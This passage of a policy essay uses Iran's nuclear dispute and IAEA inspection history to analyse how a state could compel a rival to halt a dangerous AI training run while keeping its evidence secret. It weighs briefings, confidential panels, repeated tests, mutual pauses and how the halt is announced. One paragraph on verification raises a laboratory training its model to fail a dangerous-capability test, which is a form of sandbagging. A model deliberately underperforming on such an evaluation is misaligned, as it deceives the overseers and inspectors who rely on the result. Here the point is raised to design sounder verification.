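Iran's leaders had very publicly committed themselves to enrichment. They created a National Nuclear Technology Day, put an atom on a banknote and compared the programme to the nationalisation of Iranian oil in 1951, which ended in a coup that Britain and the United States backed. Iranian crowds chanted that nuclear energy was their undeniable right.

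Yet in July 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to remove about two thirds of its centrifuges. It also promised that for 15 years it would keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and would not enrich uranium above 3.67 percent. In return, the other side would lift most nuclear-related sanctions.

Economic pressure was an important reason. Sanctions roughly halved Iran's oil exports in 2012. Rouhani won the presidency the next year after telling voters that it was good for centrifuges to turn, but that people's lives had to run too. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had the final say, gave negotiators political cover by endorsing "heroic flexibility". He also said repeatedly that he distrusted the Americans, so he could blame others if the deal failed.

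Iran might still have refused if it had been told to stop enriching altogether, as the Security Council had ordered. The deal left it with about 5,000 working centrifuges, so Rouhani could tell Iranians that the great powers had finally recognised their right to enrich. About three quarters of Iranians approved of the deal that August, according to a University of Maryland poll, and parliament passed it in October by 161 votes to 59.

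The deal supports the view that a government can build up a national cause and still compromise on it, though reaching a compromise took nine years from the Security Council's first order. It is less encouraging about a complete halt, which Iran never accepted under the Security Council's resolutions. (It had suspended enrichment voluntarily from 2003, in an arrangement with three European governments, but resumed after about two years.)

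President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to its limits. A week earlier, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had presented documents that Israeli agents took from a Tehran warehouse, and Trump cited them when he announced his decision. Most concerned the work before 2003. An Iranian could reasonably conclude that settling an accusation doesn't stop a rival from using it again.

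Iran stayed within the limits for another year while the Europeans tried to preserve some of the economic benefits. It then broke them one at a time, announcing each step. By October 2019 approval of the deal had fallen to about 42 percent. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom the IAEA's 2011 report had named as head of the early weapons work. Within days parliament passed a law requiring more enrichment and fewer inspections. Enrichment reached 60 percent in April 2021, after sabotage at Natanz.

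Iran had good reason to do all this in the open. It wanted the United States to return to the deal, and a secret stockpile would have put no pressure on anyone. If State A broke its side of a bargain, State B might likewise restart a training run and announce it.

### Secret work before and after the accusations

Iran hid nuclear work for decades. Much of that work came before the foreign pressure, so not all of it can have been a reaction to that pressure.

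| What Iran hid | When | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with undeclared nuclear material | Late 1970s to early 2000s | No public accusation for most of the period |
| Coordinated weapons research | Late 1980s to 2003 | Mostly before the exposure of Natanz in 2002 |
| Computer modelling of a bomb | Before 2004, and 2005 to 2009 | The later work overlapped with the dispute over the file |
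| The Fordow enrichment plant | Until 2009 | The Security Council's order and threats of attack |
| Evidence at the Parchin military site | From February 2012 | The IAEA's request to visit |

The accusations in the file can't have caused the coordinated weapons research, which was the most serious item. The IAEA didn't learn about the file until 2005, and senior officials had ordered the research to stop in late 2003, according to intelligence from member states. They were concerned about security in and around Iraq, which the United States had just invaded. Staff stayed on to write up their results, then cleaned or disposed of workplaces and equipment so that little would reveal what they had been doing.

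Iran's later concealment is harder to explain. Iran told the IAEA that it built Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom, because of threats to bomb its other plants. That is believable, since building inside a mountain is an expensive way to hide a plant if inspectors are the only concern, but it doesn't explain why Iran failed to declare the plant on time. Iran may have wanted both protection from bombs and the option of a weapon.

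Iran was probably hiding evidence of past activity at Parchin. The agency suspected that a building there had once held a steel chamber for explosives tests. After it asked for access in February 2012, satellite images showed workers demolishing five nearby structures, changing the building's walls and roof, and scraping the surrounding ground. When inspectors entered in September 2015, they found no chamber. Iran said it had used the building to store chemicals for explosives, but the agency's samples did not support that. The agency concluded that the alterations had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

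The accusations therefore seem to have led Iran to destroy evidence, and perhaps to protect what it already had, but there is little sign that they provoked a new weapons programme. In Iraq, by contrast, the Osirak raid does seem to have provoked one. However, the agency knew much less about Iran after 2003 than before, so it may have missed later work. In the earlier decision model, cheating is worthwhile when detection is unlikely enough, and Iran made some of its largest secret investments before anyone was looking closely.

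### What the bombs changed

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran responded the same day by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on the morning of 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States later joined the war, which lasted 12 days. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency has never inspected the plant and doesn't know exactly where it is.

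Iranian lawmakers voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the president approved the move a week later, according to UN News (2025). The law let Iran's Supreme National Security Council withhold inspections until certain security conditions were met, as the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* explains. Inspectors still returned to the Bushehr power station at the end of August, and in September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume wider inspections.

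That agreement soon collapsed. European governments triggered the return of the old UN sanctions that autumn, and Iran declared the agreement void after the IAEA's board passed another critical resolution in November. Even so, PBS reported that by late February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into nearly every undamaged facility at least once. It refused them access to the bombed facilities.

On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Khamenei and other senior officials. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, quotes the agency as reporting that it then stopped its verification work in Iran. By June, according to Al-Monitor (2026), Iran's enriched uranium had become a major obstacle in talks to end the war, and Trump was insisting that Iran give it up.

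The latest news is from November, when Iran told the agency that monitoring talks couldn't proceed while Trump was threatening further attacks, but reaffirmed that it would resume its obligations when conditions allowed, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Before the June 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which could be enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. The agency has been unable to verify the stockpile since the strikes.

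Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster.

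Najafi has a point about the timing. Bombing Iran reduced inspectors' access far more than withholding documents from it had. During the ten-year dispute over the alleged studies, inspectors kept visiting Iran's declared sites and measuring its declared uranium. Iran reduced their access in 2006 and 2007, but only after it was referred to the Security Council and faced new sanctions, so those cuts are weak evidence about the effect of keeping the file secret. After the bombing began, parliament voted within two weeks to stop cooperating.

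The two causes overlap, though. Iran also complained to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and insisted that the agency keep what it knows confidential. Once a country expects another attack, an inspector who finds its surviving uranium may also reveal to its enemies where to strike. Iran would have that worry whether or not it was building a bomb, so its obstruction, like Iraq's, is weak evidence of cheating, even though the missing uranium is a serious danger.

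### Forecasting State B from Iran

Iran's case gives good reason to expect State B's government to call the evidence fabricated, even after seeing some of it. That denial would not reliably predict what B does, since Iran accepted inspections and limits in 2015 while still denying everything. A compromise becomes much more likely if B's leaders can comply without admitting that the accusation was true and can keep part of what they were told to give up.

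A deal like Iran's would be harder to copy for AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium and count centrifuges, so the great powers could let Iran keep some of both. If A objects to one dangerous model, letting B train it a little makes no sense, although a lower cap on computing power might. The great powers could also offer to lift sanctions. If A orders a halt without having imposed sanctions, it would have to offer something else, such as chips or a promise to stop its own training.

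Speed is a bigger difference. The IAEA took ten years to close the matter after learning of the alleged studies, while a large training run takes months. B could finish the run before the two sides agreed on which documents its experts could see.

Iran's leaders, like North Korea's, already knew whether the accusation was true. B's leaders might not know, so the fact that disclosure didn't sway Iran's leaders is weak evidence that it would fail in B.

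B would probably have more power than Iran as well. Iran was decades behind the countries accusing it and depended on selling oil. A country with leading AI laboratories might be able to retaliate against A's economy, and would need a better offer before it gave way.

The events since June 2025 are most relevant to what happens if B refuses. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows bombing a data centre, which might well stop the run. But B could then shut out the inspectors who had been counting its chips, and A would know much less about the chips that survived.

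## Choosing who sees the evidence and who announces the halt

Letting Iran's officials read the file against them without keeping a copy settled very little. Even if State A can never publish its evidence, it can influence who reads it, who announces the halt, which laboratories have to stop and what State B's government hears beforehand. These choices affect different outcomes. A confidential briefing might persuade B's president to abandon a secret training run without making voters any less angry. A trusted spokesman might calm the voters even if the secret run continues.

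### Briefing State B's leaders

A could let B's president and a few advisers read the file. This should mainly make B less likely to continue training in secret. In the earlier model, B's leaders would cheat if the chance of detection was below 30 percent, but if they believed the training was dangerous, they would cheat only if it was below 16 percent. The briefing would also give the president a reason to cite for complying, which might reduce public opposition to compliance. Hostility to A would probably stay about the same, because the public would know no more than before.

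Private confrontation worked in Taiwan. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States. American officials then privately pressed Taiwan to end its secret weapons work, and it shut down its largest research reactor. However, Taiwan depended on the United States for its defence and could hardly refuse. The CIA had also got Chang out first, so Taiwan could no longer imprison him if he was named as the source.

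Rivals are harder to convince. In December 2017 President Putin thanked President Trump for a CIA tip that helped Russia stop a terrorist attack in St Petersburg. In March 2024, when the war in Ukraine had made relations far worse, American officials warned Moscow that extremists were planning another attack. Putin publicly called Western warnings blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall just outside Moscow. Russian officials said afterwards that the American information had been too general to act on.

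That warning concerned a danger to Russians, and the Americans wanted nothing in return. An order to stop training would demand a great deal of B, so its leaders would have more reason to suspect a trick. They could believe the file and still deny it in public, knowing that A couldn't answer. A could agree to brief B only if B publicly confirmed that the briefing had taken place. B could then no longer complain, as Moscow did over Salisbury, that its accuser had told it nothing, but it could still call the file a forgery.

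The risk to A's source is serious, because B's security services could list everyone who had access to the test results. The results could also make B's leaders want the model. A defence minister who learns that it can break into almost any computer network may decide that the country needs it.

### Giving the file to a panel

The political scientists Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call A's problem a disclosure dilemma. A state gains from exposing a rival's violation, but exposure also lets others adapt in ways that hurt that state. When Germany released drone photographs from the former Yugoslavia, for example, it alerted Serbian leaders, who could then destroy the mass graves. Removing the sensitive details doesn't solve the problem, because the claim then sounds like a bare assertion from a country with an obvious interest in the outcome.

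Carnegie and Carson's solution is an international body that can keep secrets, which they compare to a bank vault. A state gives its raw intelligence to a few officials there, the body's experts check it against other sources, and the body publishes its conclusion but not the intelligence. The body needs a reputation for neutrality, which it can build partly by rejecting faulty information from states.

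Once the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had rules to protect confidential material, the United States shared intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) also found that states gave the IAEA more intelligence after the agency got better at protecting it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. But the agency's reforms came as the Cold War ended, so better secrecy may not fully explain these changes.

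This account explains why A would hand over its file much better than it explains whether people in B would accept the verdict. The IAEA is one of the main examples, and Iran rejected its findings for years. A panel would probably be better at persuading other governments. If they believed the finding, they would be more willing to punish B for cheating, which should make it less attractive for B to continue training in secret.

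The arrangement also lets A decide what the panel sees. As Carnegie and Carson point out, states can share or withhold secrets to choose who faces scrutiny. A could report B's dangerous training runs and keep quiet about its own. People in B would be right to worry about this even if every document in the file were genuine.

Scientists from B could sit on the panel, and their agreement should reduce both hostility to A and opposition to complying. Nobody seems to have tested this. The arrangement could fail badly if B's government ordered its scientists to dissent, or if its security services made them describe what they had read. Each extra reader also makes a leak more likely. If each one had a 2 percent chance of leaking the file, the chance of a leak would be about 10 percent with five readers and 33 percent with twenty.

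### When a state exploits the inspectors

The UN inspectors in Iraq lost much of their standing because of the kind of intelligence sharing that Carnegie and Carson recommend. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) considers such sharing critical to verification, despite the risks to both inspectors and intelligence agencies. The agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity, but inspectors have the legitimacy to go and look.

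These inspectors worked for the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). On 6 January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to gather information on Saddam Hussein's security services, and that this information had helped it choose targets for air strikes the previous December. Washington confirmed part of the story, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. At UNSCOM's request, the United States had installed equipment to intercept coded Iraqi radio messages. It gave UNSCOM the parts about weapons and kept the rest to itself.

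Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a worse report in March that American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's video equipment to eavesdrop on Iraqi commanders. The eavesdropping was unrelated to banned weapons, and UNSCOM's leaders said they hadn't known about it.

Arms Control Today judged that the earlier revelations "may have fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility.

 

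Its head, Richard Butler, announced in February that he would not seek another term, and the Security Council replaced the commission that December. The spying made the inspections harder to revive, though it didn't end them, since Iraq had already stopped cooperating in 1998. Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, reported that some officials feared damage to other UN disarmament work too.

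A UN panel recommended using its own employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. A treaty body for AI could adopt the same rule and bar A's technicians from installing or running the body's equipment. One discovery like the antennas would prove B's containment narrative partly true, and people in B would remember it at the next halt.

### Letting State B's laboratories repeat the test

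If the evidence is a test result, A may not need to show it to anyone. The treaty body could give B's laboratory the same test to run on its own model. Engineers and officials in B would then see the result for themselves, which should make B less likely to continue training in secret. B's own scientists could also vouch for the danger, which should reduce opposition to complying.

Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite a Cold War precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding a treaty limit of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests. The accusation relied on seismic readings taken far away, and many seismologists thought the administration overestimated the size of the explosions because shock waves travelled more easily through the rock at the Soviet site than in Nevada. In 1988 each country let the other's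 scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The two governments then agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990. Relations were improving quickly at the time, which must have helped.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, gives some idea of what both sides might accept. It examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, discusses three complementary approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and considers how to develop methods that both countries trust. "B is building something dangerous" is too vague to check, but "this model passes this test" might be specific enough.

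Others have suggested tools that could help. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong favours tests that third parties can repeat, and notes that cryptography can prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a data centre, verified by both sides, that runs computations while protecting each side's secrets. One side could supply the test and the other the model, without either revealing its part.

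None of this commits a government, and Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity. Even companies in the same country find mutual testing difficult. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. B's laboratories would have more to lose by letting a rival test an unfinished model.

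They might also cheat, for example by training the model to fail the test. A request to run one particular test on one particular model would show B's security services almost exactly what had leaked. The treaty body could disguise its interest by sending the same twenty tests to every large laboratory in every member state. If B's model then passed the test for the dangerous capability, the halt could rest on that result instead of A's file.

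Police forces use a similar method, called parallel construction, to hide how an investigation began. It is controversial because defendants can't challenge evidence they don't know about. If B later learned that the routine tests had been a cover, its government could rightly complain of deception. Repeating a test also doesn't help if the accusation concerns a hidden data centre, because whoever runs it will not volunteer its model for testing.

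### Choosing who speaks

People tend to judge a foreign demand partly by who makes it. In the experiment by Grossman and colleagues, Israelis were more open to concessions when the pressure came from a close ally, but Frye found no clear difference between telling Russians about American sanctions and telling them about European ones. Gruffydd-Jones ran a survey experiment in China on foreign pressure over women's rights. It supported the view that such pressure can make people think about defending the nation instead of about the violations, and make them more satisfied with their government's behaviour. But Gruffydd-Jones notes that in some other experiments, foreign criticism made people more critical of their government.

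The most detailed evidence on how to present a foreign penalty comes from Hungary and Poland, where the European Union (EU) accused the governments of breaking its basic values. For *In defense of international sanctions*, Blauberger, Makaradze and Spilker surveyed 2,000 people online in each country in March 2023. Their conjoint experiment randomly varied several features of the proposed sanctions to estimate the effect of each one. Respondents saw five pairs of possible EU sanctions on their own country, chose one from each pair and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

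| What varied | Hungary | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| The accusation | Undermining judges' independence won most support | Same |
| EU governments in favour (15, 20 or 25 of 27) | 20 did best, 25 worst | Same |
| Domestic opposition parties | A divided opposition did worst | Opposition support for sanctions did best |
| Basis of the accusation | Complaints by local civil society groups did best | Same |
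| The government's rights | Little effect | A right to appeal in court helped |
| Size of the funding cut | A 50 percent cut did worst | No clear effect |

The median rating was 4, the middle of the scale, and 46 percent in Hungary and 43 percent in Poland gave a 5 or higher, so outrage was far from universal. Blame depended heavily on party loyalty. In both countries, 56 percent of government supporters blamed the EU for the sanctions. Among people who supported neither side, 8 percent in Hungary and 11 percent in Poland blamed the EU, and about half blamed their own government.

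Blauberger and colleagues suggest that 25 governments did worse than 20 because respondents felt their country was being cornered. Hungary and Poland were both in trouble with the EU, so 25 of 27 may have sounded like every other member against those two. An imposer that recruits every possible ally for a halt might therefore make B's public more defiant, although the same coalition could frighten B's leaders into obeying.

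The evidence that procedural fairness matters is weaker than the study's conclusion implies. Apart from the right to appeal in Poland, procedure made little difference. The study also concludes that people prefer equal treatment, but respondents in neither country cared whether the accusation came from an annual report on all EU members or a special report on their own country. The researchers ran the same experiment in Bulgaria, where procedure again hardly mattered and misuse of EU money was the most persuasive accusation. The published version, *International sanctions and domestic backlash* (2026), still describes procedural fairness as important for public support.

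Another Polish survey experiment, *Enforcement and public opinion*, found that arguments about the sanctions' procedural fairness had no detectable effect, but telling people how widely other Poles supported judicial independence made the sanctions seem more legitimate. If polls showed that most people in B wanted limits on dangerous AI, publicising those polls might help more than explaining the treaty body's rules. *Enforcing the Rule of Law in the EU* (Stiansen, Naurin and colleagues, 2023) found that EU action in Poland neither turned the public against the government's practices nor rallied people behind the government.

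These studies are mainly evidence about opposition to complying. They apply only loosely to B, which would be facing a rival with secret evidence, whereas Hungary and Poland had chosen to join the EU, the accusations were public and the penalty was the loss of EU money. But a trusted domestic voice seems likely to help in B's case too, at least among people who don't already support the government.

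That voice could be an opposition leader, or a well-known scientist in a country without a real opposition. Either would risk being called a traitor, especially if they hadn't seen the evidence. The head of B's AI safety institute would be safer after repeating the test. Earlier, B's president had the option of pretending that B's scientists had found the problem. If they had confirmed it, the president could say that instead.

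### Making everyone stop

If A's laboratories also had to stop, B's government could no longer object that the terms were unequal. This should reduce hostility to the imposer. B might also be less likely to continue training in secret, because it would have less reason to fear falling behind.

A could also signal its sincerity by stopping training at its own laboratories. Suppose a sincere imposer would accept this 60 percent of the time and one acting on a pretext only 10 percent. In the earlier calculation, secrecy lowered an undecided person's belief in A's sincerity from 50 to 42 percent. If A also stopped its own training, that belief would rise to about 82 percent, nearly as high as the 86 percent it would reach if A published the evidence. A hostile person's belief would rise from 10 to 33 percent.

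The effect is much smaller if people in B think a freeze suits A because A is ahead. If they expect an insincere A to stop 40 percent of the time, the undecided person ends up barely above 50 percent. A general halt would also anger people in A, whose leaders might prefer to drop the matter.

A binding order might not be necessary. In July 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published a proposal for "AI safety in parallel", in which the United States and China each take their own safety measures because strong mutual agreements are probably out of reach for now. A and B could similarly each order their own laboratories to stop on the same day. Neither president would have to obey the other. But each country could restart as easily as it stopped, and both would need a way to check that the other had stopped.

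### Delivering the order

Private notice would give B's president time to prepare an explanation before newspapers published their own. It should help most with opposition to complying, because a leader who hasn't yet promised to defy A can comply without breaking a promise. Such a notice could go through the system for reporting AI incidents described in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

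Carnegie and Carson give another reason for discretion in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*. They argue that exposing violations can weaken the rules, because it shows how common cheating is and makes each violation look more threatening to other states. A public accusation against B might persuade a third country to restart its own training.

B might use the time to hide things. Iran altered the buildings at Parchin after inspectors asked to visit, and copying a model takes far less work than demolishing a building. The treaty body could ask B to freeze the run and preserve its records at once, then wait a few days before announcing anything. If B kept training during those days, the body could discuss that violation without mentioning A's file.

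A fixed review date might also make compliance easier for the president of B to defend to voters, because the president could promise them a decision in 90 days. In May 2000 the Security Council imposed a twelve-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, and let it lapse a year later. The sanctions on Iraq, by contrast, had no end date, so any permanent member could veto their removal.

But B might wait for the date, keeping its team together and its code ready. The review would also achieve little if it relied on the same secret file. Tying the review to another run of the test would give B's laboratories a goal, such as removing the dangerous ability.

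The order could also avoid saying that B had done anything wrong. Iran accepted limits in 2015 while denying that it had ever had a weapons programme. Such wording could be accurate, because a laboratory that discovers a dangerous ability halfway through training may have broken no rule. The wording would help less if A's politicians started calling B a cheat as soon as B complied, and Iran's experience after 2018 would give B reason to expect that.

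### Two announcements of the same halt

In one version of the State B halt, A's president announces it on television, and B's president learns of it from the broadcast. A's president says that A's intelligence services have found a dangerous model in B, that the evidence must stay secret, and that the treaty body has ordered B's laboratories to stop until further notice.

In the other version, the treaty body asks every large laboratory to run a set of tests, and B's model passes the one for a dangerous capability. The body tells B's president privately, and B freezes the training run. Five days later, the head of B's safety institute announces a 90-day pause that applies to every member state.

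| Choice | A's president announces | B's institute announces | Outcome it should change most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the grounds | A and the treaty body | B's leaders and laboratory too | Covert continuation |
| Who can vouch for the danger | Foreigners | B's own scientists | Opposition to complying |
| Who speaks | A rival's leader | A domestic expert | Hostility to the imposer |
| Who stops | B | Everyone, including A | Hostility to the imposer |
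| Notice | None | Five days, with the run frozen | Opposition to complying |
| End date | None | Review and new test after 90 days | Opposition to complying |
| Blame | B built a dangerous model | No accusation | Opposition to complying |

The effect on the rally is harder to predict. B's president might become more popular by defying A in the first version, or by appearing responsible in the second.

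If A could change only part of the first announcement, it would probably gain more by having B's laboratory repeat the test and by stopping its own laboratories than by finding a better spokesman. B's government could point out that A was behind the order no matter who announced it, but would find it harder to dismiss its own laboratory's result or A's idle chips.

The second announcement takes longer, perhaps several weeks, and a model could finish training in that time. It also needs an honest laboratory and a government willing to freeze the run. If A's evidence concerns a secret project in B's defence ministry, a request for tests would only warn the people running it. A would then have to choose between accusing B openly and watching the project longer to protect A's source.
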